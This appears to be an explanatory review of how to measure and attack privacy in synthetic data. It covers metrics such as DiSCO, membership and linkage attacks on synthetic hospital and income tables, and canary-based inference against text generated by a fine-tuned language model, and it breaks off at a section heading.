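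*Privacy risk from synthetic data* (Raab, 2024) observes that data holders have many ways to check whether a synthetic file is accurate but few to check whether it is safe, which makes them reluctant to release anything. It proposes one measure for identity disclosure and another for attribute disclosure. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2024) explains how synthpop calculates them.

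### Replicated uniques and DiSCO

The data holder first chooses the *keys*, facts that an outsider might already know about a person, such as age and home town. For attribute disclosure, it also chooses a *target*, the fact the outsider wants to learn. The calculation then simulates an intruder who looks up a known person in the synthetic file and believes the file is real. This assumption is pessimistic, but synthetic files do get stolen. A thief once took Raab's laptop with synthetic data on it, though she had encrypted the data and labelled it as fake.

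*Replicated uniques*, or repU, measures identity disclosure. It is the percentage of original records whose combination of keys occurs exactly once in the original data and exactly once in the synthetic data.

The measure of attribute disclosure is *DiSCO*, short for "Disclosive in Synthetic Correct in Original". For each original record, the program does the following:

1. It looks for the record's combination of keys in the synthetic file.
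2. If the combination is there, it checks whether every synthetic record with those keys has the same value of the target. If so, the intruder will feel certain of the answer.
3. It checks whether this answer is true of the original record.

DiSCO is the percentage of original records that pass all three steps. Write *d*(*q*) and *s*(*q*) for the numbers of original and synthetic records with key combination *q*, *d*(*q*,*t*) and *s*(*q*,*t*) for those that also have target value *t*, and *N* for the number of original records. Then

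repU = 100 × (number of *q* with *d*(*q*) = 1 and *s*(*q*) = 1) / *N*

DiSCO = 100 × (sum of *d*(*q*,*t*) over all *q* and *t* with *s*(*q*,*t*) = *s*(*q*) > 0) / *N*.

Suppose the hospital has ten patients and generates ten synthetic ones. The keys are age group and home, and the target is the diagnosis.

| Age and home | Original patients | Synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50s, village | porphyria | porphyria |
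| 20s, town | anaemia | haemophilia |
| 30s, town | haemophilia | none |
| 40s, town | anaemia, anaemia | anaemia, haemophilia |
| 60s, city | anaemia, anaemia, haemophilia | anaemia, anaemia, anaemia |
| 70s, city | anaemia, anaemia | anaemia, haemophilia |
| 30s, city | none | anaemia |

The first three rows each contain one original patient. The first two also each contain exactly one synthetic patient, so repU is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

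For DiSCO, nine of the ten original patients have keys that appear in the synthetic file. For five of the nine, all the synthetic records with the patient's key share one diagnosis: the villager, the townsperson in their 20s and the three city patients in their 60s. The intruder would be wrong about the townsperson and the city patient with haemophilia, leaving three correct answers out of ten patients, so DiSCO is 30%. Someone holding the original file could have learned seven of the ten diagnoses (70%) with certainty. Raab treats the difference, here 40 percentage points, as the protection that synthesis provides.

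The townsperson in their 20s counts towards repU even though an intruder who finds the matching row learns a false diagnosis. Two of the three DiSCO cases are hardly more worrying, because seven of the ten original patients have anaemia and an intruder could have guessed that diagnosis without the file. The porphyria diagnosis is the only one that would give an intruder new information.

### The developers' own example

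Raab and colleagues applied the measures to 5,000 records from a Polish quality-of-life survey, with sex, age, region and size of place as the keys. The combination of these keys was unique for 48% of respondents in the original data. In the synthetic file, repU was 14.9%, or 743 people.

They then took a depression score as the target. An intruder would find the key combinations of 65% of respondents in the synthetic file. The intruder would feel certain of the score for 34% of respondents (1,709 people), but would be right for only 9.5% (477 people). The original data would have revealed the scores of 53%.

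An intruder who felt certain would thus be wrong nearly three times out of four. An older measure called *TCAP* reports the share of confident guesses that are correct. The developers prefer DiSCO because it also counts people the intruder cannot find as protected, so it falls when an agency releases fewer synthetic records, while TCAP barely changes. DiSCO estimates how many people are exposed, while TCAP estimates how far an intruder should trust a confident guess.

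DiSCO was highest for a question about working abroad, at 52%, or 2,605 people. Of these, 2,482 had answered no, as had 89% of all respondents. Marital status was second, partly because 91 of the 92 respondents aged 19 were single. The software flags such patterns so that the data holder can exclude them. With the "no" answers excluded, DiSCO for working abroad fell to about 2.5%, or the 123 people whose less predictable answer the intruder would have got right.

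### Learning about a population or about a participant

The guess that a 19-year-old in Poland is single also works for people who never took part in the survey, like the insurer's guesses about patients of another hospital. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a generalisable inference does not breach confidentiality. The inference may still harm someone, but the paper does not attribute that harm to the method that protects the data, since agencies publish statistics so that people can generalise from them.

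In their contrasting example, a dataset reveals that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. Revealing this breaches the men's confidentiality because it is a fact about them that nobody could have predicted from 43-year-olds elsewhere.

Excluding patterns by a mechanical rule is therefore risky. The developers of synthpop tried counting only disclosures that rested on a single record, which made most of the figures very low. They dropped this rule because it missed small groups whose members all had the same answer, as the ten men did. They now prefer that the data holder name the patterns to exclude. This is more accurate if the data holder is honest and careful, but it leaves the decision to someone who usually wants to release the file.

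A more direct method is to leave some people out of the data used to generate the synthetic file. Raab generated a file from 80% of the Polish respondents, then looked up both those people and the remaining 20% in it. She was trying out the approach of *Anonymeter*, a privacy-testing tool that, as in the insurer example, counts only the excess among participants over outsiders as a leak. For the depression score, DiSCO was 9.5% among participants and 4.2% among outsiders, so general patterns explain less than half of the participants' figure.

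For working abroad, the figures were 49% and 31%. This 18-point gap was the largest, although the other analysis had attributed the results for this question to common knowledge. The gap probably arises because the intruder has to find a person's keys in the file before learning anything, and participants' combinations of keys reappear there more often than outsiders' do. Once the keys appear, the answer to whether the person has worked abroad is nearly always no. The gap would then reveal something about who took part in the survey but very little about who had worked abroad. Data holders therefore need both analyses. Pilgram and colleagues add that an excess among participants should count as unacceptable only if the absolute success rate is also too high.

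In *RAPID*, Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) propose a measure that does not try to separate participants from the population. They assume an attacker who trains a prediction model on the synthetic file instead of looking for exact matches. This addresses a weakness of DiSCO, which counts the townsperson with haemophilia in the toy table as safe only because no synthetic patient has the same keys. A model could still guess the diagnosis from similar patients. In *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, Hu and Bowen (2023) likewise warn that simple matching may underestimate the risk.

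Templ and colleagues used synthpop to make a synthetic version of a realistic artificial population modelled on a European income survey. A model trained on the synthetic version correctly predicted the marital status of 82% of the artificial population. RAPID adjusts for how common each answer is, but it does not remove the link between age and marriage, so it would still count most of the single 19-year-olds as at risk of disclosure. Its designers accept this because they want to measure how often an attacker could be confidently right, whatever the reason. This is worth measuring before publishing a file, but a high score is not evidence that anyone's own record leaked.

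### Comparison with a sample of real records

A DiSCO of 9.5% is hard to judge on its own, and Raab and colleagues decline to set a threshold for release. In *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data*, Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022) offer a more familiar benchmark, the random samples of real census records that statistical agencies already publish. These samples usually contain between 1% and 10% of the records. If a synthetic file is as risky as a 2% sample, an agency that publishes 2% samples has little reason to object to releasing it.

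They drew 100 samples of each of 22 sizes from four sets of census records and scored every sample for usefulness and risk. They scored synthetic files in the same way and looked for the sample size with the closest score. The risk score was based on TCAP, adjusted for what an intruder would achieve by guessing from the overall distribution of answers. It assumes that the intruder knows between three and six facts about a person and that the person is in the data. The second assumption is reasonable for a census, which is supposed to include everyone, but knowing that someone is in the hospital's data would already reveal that they have the blood disorder.

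| Census | Synthpop file as useful as a sample of | As risky as a sample of |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1991 | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Canada, 2011 | 20–30% | 2–3% |
| Fiji, 2007 | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| Rwanda, 2012 | 20–30% | 1–2% |

In Canada and Rwanda, synthesis produced files as useful as a large sample of real records but only as risky as a small one. In the United Kingdom, it offered no better balance of usefulness and risk than a sample. A neural network called CTGAN did much worse on the British data. Its file was about as useful as a sample of less than 0.5% and as risky as one of 2–3%, so an agency would have done better to publish a small sample of real records.

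Little and colleagues warn that their source data were samples, so the results may not hold for a full census. Their score also leaves out identity disclosure, which is possible with real records but mostly not with fully synthetic ones, so it understates the samples' risk. Two files with equal scores can also distribute risk differently. A 10% sample publishes the actual row of one person in ten and no row for anybody else, whereas a person's risk from a synthetic file depends on how unusual they are and how closely the generator has fitted their data.

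### An intruder's probability of success

Bayesian methods start from a much better-informed intruder. Hu (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data*, describes the usual worst case, in which the intruder knows every original record except one. At the hospital, this would be someone who has the records of the other 999 patients and wants the woman's. The intruder lists the records she might have and, for each candidate *y*, works out how likely the generator would have been to produce the released file if *y* were hers. Bayes' rule then gives

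P(*y* | file, other records) ∝ P(file | *y*, other records) × P(*y* | other records).

The last term is the intruder's belief before seeing the file, and it strongly affects what the intruder concludes. Suppose the file is four times as likely if the woman has porphyria as if she has anaemia. An intruder who thought the two equally probable would then put porphyria at 80%, while one who had given it a 1 in 100 chance would put it at about 4%.

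This approach separates the participant from the population more cleanly than DiSCO does. The intruder can already learn the general patterns from the other 999 records, so the file adds information only to the extent that the woman's own record influenced the generator.

The method is also hard to carry out. One application Hu describes used 10,000 people from the American Community Survey and 14 variables, which allow more than 8.7 million possible records. The researchers considered only 35 candidates for each person, consisting of the true record and every record that differs from it in a single variable. They gave each candidate the same starting probability, 1 in 35, and reported how highly the true record ranked and how probable it became. Hu doubts that intruders would find all 35 equally plausible. The assumption of an all-knowing intruder is also unrealistic, but the risk from a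 less knowledgeable one would be harder to compute, because the program would have to fill in all the other records the intruder does not know.

The method also requires random draws of the generator's parameters. *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data* (2021), a guide to software for the method, acknowledges that decision trees do not supply these draws. The method therefore does not directly cover files made with synthpop's default settings, which use decision trees.

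Unlike DiSCO, Bayesian estimates can allow for an intruder who knows how the generator works. Raab advises data holders to keep the details of their models secret for now. Jarmin and colleagues want agencies to publish their code, because users need to understand the errors in the data and outsiders cannot find mistakes in a hidden method. They also want agencies to assume that attackers have read the code when assessing risk. The duty to document provenance is a reason to publish, and an agency that publishes its method needs a stronger test than DiSCO.

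### High risk for a few people

DiSCO summarises a whole file, so it can look excellent, as an AUC can, even when the woman with porphyria is exposed. Data holders have to calculate the risk for each record to find people like her.

Hu, Savitsky and Williams (2021), in *Risk-Efficient Bayesian Data Synthesis for Privacy Protection*, measured disclosure risk for 6,208 households in an American survey of consumer spending. They replaced family income with synthetic values and left the other variables unchanged. They assume an intruder who knows a household's true income and a few of its characteristics, and wants to find its row. The risk is high if the household's synthetic income is close to the true one and few similar households have an income near it. In their example, 13 records share the known characteristics of a woman called Betty. Her risk is 10/13, or 77%, if ten of them have incomes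 far from her true income, and 38% if only five do. It is zero if her own synthetic income is far from the true one.

Hu and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by giving the most exposed households less influence on the generator. Overall risk fell, but for some households it rose by 25 percentage points, an increase that an agency looking only at the average would have missed. The generator had moved the most unusual incomes towards the middle of the range, which left moderately unusual households with fewer similar records to conceal them. Hu and colleagues call this problem "whack-a-mole", and they reduced it by calculating risks for pairs of households together.

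Traditional protection can fail the same people. Top-coding, the survey's existing method, hides only about the top 6% of incomes. Six of the ten riskiest households had incomes below $50,000, and their risk stayed above 95% with top-coding. In the synthetic file, before any reweighting, the risk was below 15% for all six. An attacker who tests for unusual people may still find others whom synthesis protects less well.

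### Text and images

Neither repU nor DiSCO transfers directly to text or images, because both need a table with columns for the keys and the target. A clinical letter has no such columns, and the detail that identifies a patient could be in any sentence. A hospital could extract age, home and diagnosis from its real and synthetic letters and calculate DiSCO from those, but the result would cover only those details. Pilgram and colleagues limited their recommendations to tables, and Hu and Bowen list text among the kinds of data that researchers still lack good methods to synthesize.

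Equivalent samples are little help either, because a hospital could not publish even 1% of its real letters, and a sample of real faces would immediately identify people. The Bayesian calculation applies in principle to any generator that assigns probabilities to its output, but nobody could list all the letters that a patient's file might have contained, or work out how each would have changed a large model.

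Distance measures transfer most easily to other kinds of data because they need only a way to score how alike two items are. *FEST* (2025), a framework for evaluating synthetic tables, includes the distance from each synthetic record to the closest original one, alongside repU and DiSCO. Pilgram and colleagues advise against using such distances on their own as evidence of privacy. A synthetic letter may resemble a real one because the generator copied it, or because doctors write thousands of letters like it. The comparison between participants and outsiders can help distinguish these cases, for letters and faces as well as tables. If the synthetic letters are no closer to the source letters than to similar letters held back from the source data, resemblance alone does not indicate copying.

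## Attacks on synthetic hospital and income records

Searching for copied rows or letters finds only the most obvious leaks. An attacker can use machine learning to detect that a person was in a generator's source data, even if the generator never reproduced that person's record. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) demonstrated this on hospital and income records in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. Until then, vendors had often argued that synthetic data was anonymous because no synthetic row belonged to a real person, and many studies had tested this claim by checking how closely synthetic rows resembled real ones. The experiment became a turning point because it measured each person's protection and compared it with what traditional anonymisation would have given them.

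### The linkage game

The hospital data contained 50,000 patient records from Texas in 2013, with 18 columns including charges, length of stay and risk of death. The income data, a standard test set called Adult, covered 45,222 people from a 1994 US census database.

Stadler and colleagues tested five generators. IndHist draws each column separately from the values in the source data. BayNet learns which columns depend on which others. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real rows. PrivBayes and PATE-GAN add differential privacy.

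They then played the following game many times for each person they wanted to test:

1. The attacker picks a target whose full record she knows.
2. The data holder draws 999 other records at random and tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the data holder adds either the target or another random person.
3. The data holder trains a generator on these 1,000 records and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones.
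4. The attacker studies the synthetic file and guesses whether the target was in the source.

The attacker knows which type of generator the data holder uses and has 10,000 records from the same population. She trains some generators on data that includes the target and others on data that doesn't, then trains a classifier to tell their output apart. In one version of the attack, the classifier uses only simple summaries of each column, such as the mean and the rarest category. In the others, it uses the full distribution of each column or the correlations between columns.

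The attacker's *advantage* is the share of games in which she says "yes" when the target was in the source, minus the share in which she says "yes" when the target was not. *Privacy gain* is the advantage she would have had with the real records minus her advantage with the synthetic ones. With the real records she could simply look the target up, so that advantage is 1 and

privacy gain = 1 − advantage with the synthetic file.

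If the attacker says "yes" in 90% of the games with the target and 20% of the games without, her advantage is 0.7 and the privacy gain is 0.3. A gain of 1 means she learned nothing from the file, and a gain of 0 means the file protects against this attack no better than publishing the real records would.

### Why some patients gained almost nothing

For each dataset, Stadler and colleagues picked five people at random and five outliers, who had rare characteristics or extreme values such as very high hospital charges. The generators without differential privacy protected the random people almost perfectly but protected the outliers much less well. Against the attack that used simple summaries, four of the five Texas outliers had an average privacy gain below 0.8 with all three generators, and one had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN.

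A very large hospital bill raises the average of a 1,000-row file and widens its range. If a generator reproduces either statistic, the synthetic data carries evidence that the patient was in the file, even if no synthetic row resembles that patient. An ordinary patient's record changes these statistics too little for an attacker to measure.

Exposed people would be hard to identify and remove in advance, because who was exposed depended on the generator and the attack. Three of the Texas outliers had privacy gains below 0.3 with CTGAN but up to 0.77 with IndHist. In the income data, the lowest gain for any outlier with IndHist was 0.64 when the attacker used simple summaries. When the attacker used correlations, the lowest gain was below 0.32, for a different person. A data holder who had chosen IndHist because it ignores correlations would hardly have expected this. To predict the gain,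 the data holder would need to know which features of the file an attacker will examine and which of those the generator preserves.

Differential privacy is meant to remove this uncertainty by limiting an attacker's advantage against everyone in the data. The limit depends on a number called epsilon, with smaller values giving stronger protection. At an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker's advantage cannot exceed *e*^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, so everyone's privacy gain should be above 0.89. Two of the five Texas outliers had a privacy gain below 0.1. The fault was in the software, not the theory. The software read the range of each column and its list of categories directly from the real records, outside the protected calculation, so a patient with the highest bill widened the range in a way an attacker could see. Once Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and categories separately, most outliers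 got the promised protection.

Taking the ranges from other data is harder for a data holder with unusual data, who may have no other source for them. It also reduced accuracy. When the ranges came from other patients, BayNet's average for one type of hospital charge was off by about $215,000, compared with $9,000 when they came from the real records. The true average was around $10,000.

### Against traditional anonymisation

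Stadler and colleagues ran the same game on files anonymised by a procedure based on one from NHS England. The procedure groups categories, removes rare ones, caps high values and ensures that at least ten people share each combination of demographic facts. It protected two of the five Texas outliers well, but the other three gained 0.3 or less under at least one attack. With BayNet, these three gained at least 0.48 against the simple-summary attack, but one of the two patients whom anonymisation had protected well gained only 0.62 against the correlation attack, down from 1.0.

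The anonymised file was more useful than the synthetic ones. Models predicting a patient's risk of death were right 72.2% of the time when trained on 1,000 real records, 70.5% with anonymised records and 68.0% with synthetic records from BayNet. With PrivBayes at an epsilon of 10, a weak privacy setting, accuracy was 62.0%. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional methods, and that its trade-off is less predictable.

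Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, dispute this. Their best objection is that the files without the target contained no comparable outliers, so the classifier had learned to detect any outlier. When they put a different outlier into those files, the attacker raised many more false alarms and the privacy gain rose. If several Texans had bills of that size, a trace of one large bill does not identify any of them. The objection is much weaker for a person with a unique characteristic, because nobody else could have left the same trace.

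Sarmin and colleagues also argue that the differentially private generators only seemed to break their guarantee, because the files with and without the target followed different distributions. This cannot be right, because differential privacy limits the effect of one record for every pair of datasets that differ only in that record, however unusual it is. The leaked ranges are a better explanation, although Stadler and colleagues acknowledged that a small gap remained after the repair.

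A third complaint is that the NHS-style procedure capped high bills before release, while the generators were trained on uncapped ones. Sarmin and colleagues capped the bills for both and found that synthetic data then offered the better trade-off. This comparison is fairer, but some of the protection now comes from the capping, a traditional method. Capped bills are also of no use for studying the most expensive patients.

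### Attackers who know only a few facts

The attacker in the linkage game knows the target's whole record and learns only whether it was used to make the synthetic data. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, studied attribute disclosure instead, where the attacker knows only a few facts about the target, such as age, sex and education. They ran 14 attacks against 13 methods of producing a file, including two traditional ones, and found that the choice of method affected the risk far more than the choice of attack.

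They also compared people whose records were in the source data with people whose records were not. In one test on 1,000 income records, the attackers had to infer which of two income brackets a person belonged to. The scores below give extra weight to the rarer bracket, and always guessing the more common one would score 50.

| Method | People in the source | Other people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
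| Cell suppression (traditional) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping (traditional) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

Attackers could guess incomes well from Synthpop's file, but they could do so almost as accurately for people who weren't in the original data as for those who were. TabDDPM is a *diffusion model*, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic rows step by step. Its output was as informative as Synthpop's about people outside the original data, but revealed considerably more about people in it, with the risk concentrated among those with rare characteristics. These results support the warning about outliers but count against the claim that synthetic data is no improvement on older methods, since the two older methods were among the three that leaked most.

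Golob and colleagues also compared this kind of attack with membership inference. The methods ranked almost identically under both attacks, but the individuals found to be at risk differed in roughly a third of cases. A data holder who has tested for only one attack may therefore have missed people who are at risk from the other.

### How a file can pass a distance check and still leak

Few data holders run such attacks, which can require training a thousand generators. The usual substitute is *distance to closest record*, or DCR. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found it used in commercial products, medical research and papers that introduce new generators.

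To run the check, the data holder measures the distance from each synthetic row to the most similar source record, then takes the 5th percentile of these distances, which describes the rows closest to a real person. The data holder does the same for real records held back from training. The file passes if the synthetic rows are no closer to the source than the held-back records are.

Suppose the hospital's file has four columns, for age group, sex, home and diagnosis, and distance is the number of columns in which two records differ. The woman with porphyria is the only patient from her village. The synthetic file contains this row:

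| | Age | Sex | Home | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record | 50s | female | village | porphyria |
| Synthetic row | 30s | male | village | anaemia |
| Closest source record | 30s | male | town | anaemia |

The synthetic row differs from her record in three columns and from its closest source record in one. If every other synthetic row and every held-back patient also differs from its closest source record in one column, the two percentiles are equal and the file passes. But the generator could have learned the village's name only from her record. Anyone who knows that she is the only possible patient from that village can conclude that she is in the data and therefore has a blood disorder.

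Only one person in the Adult income data has "Holland-Netherlands" as country of origin. Yao and colleagues found that this value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files CTGAN generated when that person's record was in its training data, and in none when it was not. Every file passed the distance check, but a membership inference attack on this person reached an AUC of 0.94.

This was the most extreme record in a large experiment. Yao and colleagues produced more than 10,000 synthetic files with three generators and three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every file passed DCR and two similar checks, yet attacks on outliers often succeeded. For the files BayNet generated from the Adult data, they attacked all 1,000 people in the source and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, so the risk was not limited to a few unusual people. Where some files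 failed the checks, the attacks worked no better on them than on the files that passed.

*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that the check can also report a danger that does not exist, because where real records cluster, a synthetic row will fall close to one of them even if the generator never saw that record.

A data holder who relies on DCR can thus publish a dangerous file or withhold a harmless one. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) attributes DCR's popularity to incentives, because such checks are cheap, easy to automate and easy to describe to customers. It adds that some vendors instead cite security certificates, which cover how a company handles data and do not test what an attacker could infer from its output.

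### Blending a patient's neighbours

Some generators take one real record as a *seed*, find the *k* records most similar to it and blend these into a synthetic record, without learning a general model. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, August 2026) reported attacks on three such methods that people have used to share health data.

SMOTE, the oldest of these methods, picks one of the *k* neighbours at random and places the synthetic record somewhere on the straight line between that neighbour and the seed. If the seed is 52 years old and the neighbour is 56, a synthetic patient a quarter of the way along is 53, and every other number also moves a quarter of the way towards the neighbour's value. Avatar, which the French company Octopize sells, takes a random weighted average of the *k* neighbours and leaves out the seed. Simulant builds the synthetic patient column by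 column from different neighbours and adds noise.

Every synthetic record therefore has one real person as its origin, and a linkage attack tries to find that person. Lautraite and colleagues gave their attacker all the real records as well as the synthetic file. The attacker runs the method 200 times to see what kinds of synthetic records each person tends to produce, then assigns each published record to the person whose typical output fits it best. With *k* = 10, these were the shares of correct links:

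| Source data | Guessing | Avatar | SMOTE | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 449 people with breast tumours | 0.2% | 10.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| 2,139 people with HIV | 0.05% | 29.2% | 53.8% | 2.8% |
| 20,640 Californian housing records | 0.005% | 21.5% | 35.4% | 1.8% |

Using more neighbours improves Avatar's protection, but even at *k* = 100 the attack linked 1.1%, 3.5% and 4.1% of the records, many times better than guessing. It hardly improves SMOTE's, because SMOTE uses only one neighbour for each synthetic record, however many it can choose from. Avatar's added protection also makes models trained on its output less accurate. On the tumour data, such a model was right 93% of the time at *k* = 2 and 78% at *k* = 20, against 98% with real records.

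Low values of *k* matter because two published multiple sclerosis datasets used *k* = 2. At that setting, each Avatar record lies on a line between two real patients' records. An attacker can look for synthetic records that seem to share a line, extend the lines and find where they cross. Each crossing point is probably the record of a real patient who contributed to both lines. On the tumour data, this attack recovered 122 real records, about a quarter of the total, and 80% of the attacker's proposed records were correct. On the HIV data, it recovered only ten, and more than 95% of the proposed records were wrong. Lautraite and colleagues did not try the attack on the multiple sclerosis datasets, so these results do not show how exposed those patients are.

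Avatar's own privacy measures barely indicated that records could be rebuilt. One of them, the *hidden rate*, is the share of patients whose nearest synthetic record was generated from another patient's data. It was 98% for the tumour data at *k* = 2, the setting at which the attacker rebuilt a quarter of the records.

### The regulator's opinion and the company's defence

Octopize has long cited the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in support of Avatar, and its wording has become stronger. In slides from March 2021, Octopize (2021) reported that the CNIL had evaluated the method and raised no obstacle to demonstrating its compliance with the rules. According to the company description in a press release from Health Data Hub (2022), the French body that gives researchers access to health data, the CNIL attested the method's conformity in June 2020. Octopize's *Our solutions* page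 describes Avatar as "certified compliant by the CNIL". All three are the company's account of the regulator's view. They do not establish which settings the CNIL examined or whether anyone attacked the output, and an opinion from 2020 could not have considered attacks developed later.

Lautraite and colleagues told the companies about their findings 90 days before publication and met several times with one of them, which they do not name. Octopize's *Linkage attack on synthetic data* tests an attack of almost the same design on the same HIV data, though it does not mention their study and may not be a reply to it. With the real records and *k* = 5, Octopize's attacker linked 87.1% of the synthetic records to the right person. Octopize calls this scenario unrealistic because an attacker who already has everyone's data gains nothing by linking it to a synthetic copy. With only the synthetic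 file, the attacker succeeded 2.6% of the time, which Octopize describes as barely better than chance.

The first point is sound, and Lautraite and colleagues largely agree with it. They write that their attacker hardly corresponds to real life, but defend the test as a benchmark close to the legal idea of anonymity, which a later section discusses. Neither the 87% nor the 29% estimates how many patients a stranger could identify.

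The 2.6% offers limited reassurance. Octopize's second attacker knows nothing about any real patient, so it could not have named anyone even with a perfect result. The company also compares the figure with a 2% chance of picking correctly among 50 candidates, although the file has 2,139 records. Lautraite and colleagues tested a more plausible case, in which the attacker has the synthetic file and one real person's record and looks for the synthetic record that came from it. With *k* = 10, which should protect people better than Octopize's *k* = 5, this attacker succeeded for 17% of the people in the HIV data but only 2.6% in the tumour data.

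Even this attacker already has the person's record, so finding its synthetic counterpart adds little. The line-crossing attack is a more serious problem for Octopize's defence because it recovers real records from the synthetic file alone. The attacker needs to know only the method and that *k* is 2, which researchers usually report when they publish data.

### How much a real attacker knows

Researchers throughout this literature dispute how much an attacker can realistically have. Stadler and colleagues assumed an attacker with 10,000 similar records, and Yao and colleagues assumed one who can train 1,000 generators to attack a single person. An insurer or a large hospital may have that many records, but a neighbour does not. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators (2026)* assumes somewhat less. Its attacker has a pool of records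 from the same population but does not know which ones the generator was trained on. The attack beat a standard distance-based attack at many settings. However, the pool may contain the real source records, so the attack still assumes more access than an outsider would have.

A successful attack by a well-informed attacker is poor evidence that anyone has been harmed, but a failed one is good evidence that a file is safe to publish. It is much better evidence than a weak attacker's failure, because the file will stay in circulation while outsiders acquire more data and better methods. Lautraite and colleagues withheld the code for their reconstruction attack because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of the health data already published. Requiring files to withstand a well-informed attacker will keep some harmless ones from being published, and patients may lose the research that would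 have used them.

When being in the dataset is enough to reveal a diagnosis, as with the HIV data, a hospital has good reason to assume a capable attacker. But a neighbour could expose the woman with porphyria just by searching the file for the name of the village, without having any other data or training a generator.

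## Text generated by a language model trained on private records

A doctor's letter might identify the woman with porphyria without naming her village, by mentioning her job, her brother's death and an unusual reaction to a drug. Suppose the drug company now wants letters as well as a table. The hospital cannot share the real letters, so it uses a language model to write new ones.

A language model calculates how probable each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Its developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of general text, a stage called *pre-training*. The hospital then *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection:

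1. The hospital puts a short prompt in front of each real letter, such as "This is a letter about a patient with anaemia:".
2. It trains the model to predict the letter that follows each prompt. Every step changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the words the doctor really wrote become more probable.
3. It gives the tuned model a prompt with no letter. The model picks a likely next token at random, adds it to the text, and continues until it has written a whole letter.
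4. It repeats step 3 thousands of times, releases the results and keeps the model.

Training on the woman's letter might make the model slightly more likely to write "porphyria" after "acute" in the letters it generates. Even if none of 10,000 generated letters repeats a sentence from hers, the two words may appear together more often than they would have without it, and a search for copied sentences would miss the difference.

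Researchers nevertheless often treat the absence of copying as evidence of privacy, according to Zhao and colleagues, who also criticised distance checks for tables. They screened papers from three leading AI conferences. At one, ICML 2025, few of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or an attack.

### An attack that counts word pairs

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much these traces reveal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on two public collections standing in for private ones: 43,296 film review excerpts, labelled positive or negative, and 120,000 news articles, labelled by topic. The tuned model then wrote as many synthetic texts as there were originals. These texts were realistic enough to be useful. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews judged 91.5% of real reviews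 correctly, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

The test for leaks used 1,000 *canaries*, records prepared for planting in the training data. A coin toss decided whether each canary was included, and in the main test each included canary appeared 12 times. The attacker had the text of every canary and the synthetic texts, but not the model, and had to work out which canaries the model was trained on.

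One type of attack compares the canary with every synthetic text and averages the scores of the 25 most similar ones. One version measures shared words and another measures similarity of meaning.

The other type of attack uses *n-grams*, which are sequences of *n* words. Meeus and colleagues used pairs. The attacker counts how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic texts, then estimates the probability that word *w* comes after word *v* as

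P(*w* | *v*) = (*C*(*v*,*w*) + 1) / (*C*(*v*) + *V*),

where *C* counts appearances and *V* is the number of different words. Adding 1 keeps a pair that never appears from reducing the whole score to zero. The canary's score is the product of these probabilities for all its word pairs.

Suppose the hospital's synthetic letters contain 5,000 different words and use "acute" 1,000 times. If "porphyria" follows "acute" 11 times, the estimated probability of that pair is (11 + 1)/(1,000 + 5,000), or 0.002. If it follows only five times, the probability is 0.001. The six extra occurrences double the score of the woman's letter. Some letters would score highly anyway because they use common phrases, so the attacker divides each letter's score by its average score over the output of four other generators, two trained with the canary and two without.

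Meeus and colleagues summarise the results as an AUC of up to 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news, but the exact figures depend on the canary. In this table, "ordinary" canaries are real reviews or articles, and "unusual" ones are improbable text generated by a language model.

| Canaries | Attacker has the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
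| Reviews, unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| News, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| News, unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

In every row, counting word pairs worked better than looking for similar texts, because training on a canary led the model to reproduce more of its word pairs but not more of its longer sequences. For canaries of 50 words with 16 copies in the training data, an average of 29.6 word pairs from the canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews, compared with 28.0 when the model had never seen the canary. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. A search for copied passages would therefore have found practically nothing, even though the attack did clearly better than guessing.

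When false alarms were limited to 1% of the canaries left out of the training data, counting pairs still identified only about 10% of the ordinary review canaries that were included and 5% of the news ones.

Meeus and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the rest of the private data, the training procedure, the prompts and the settings for generating text. They defend this strong assumption as a way to find the worst case. Twelve copies also seems a lot for a film review, which normally appears once. It is more plausible for a patient with a long illness, whose letters may repeat the same history a dozen times.

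### Strange text and familiar openings

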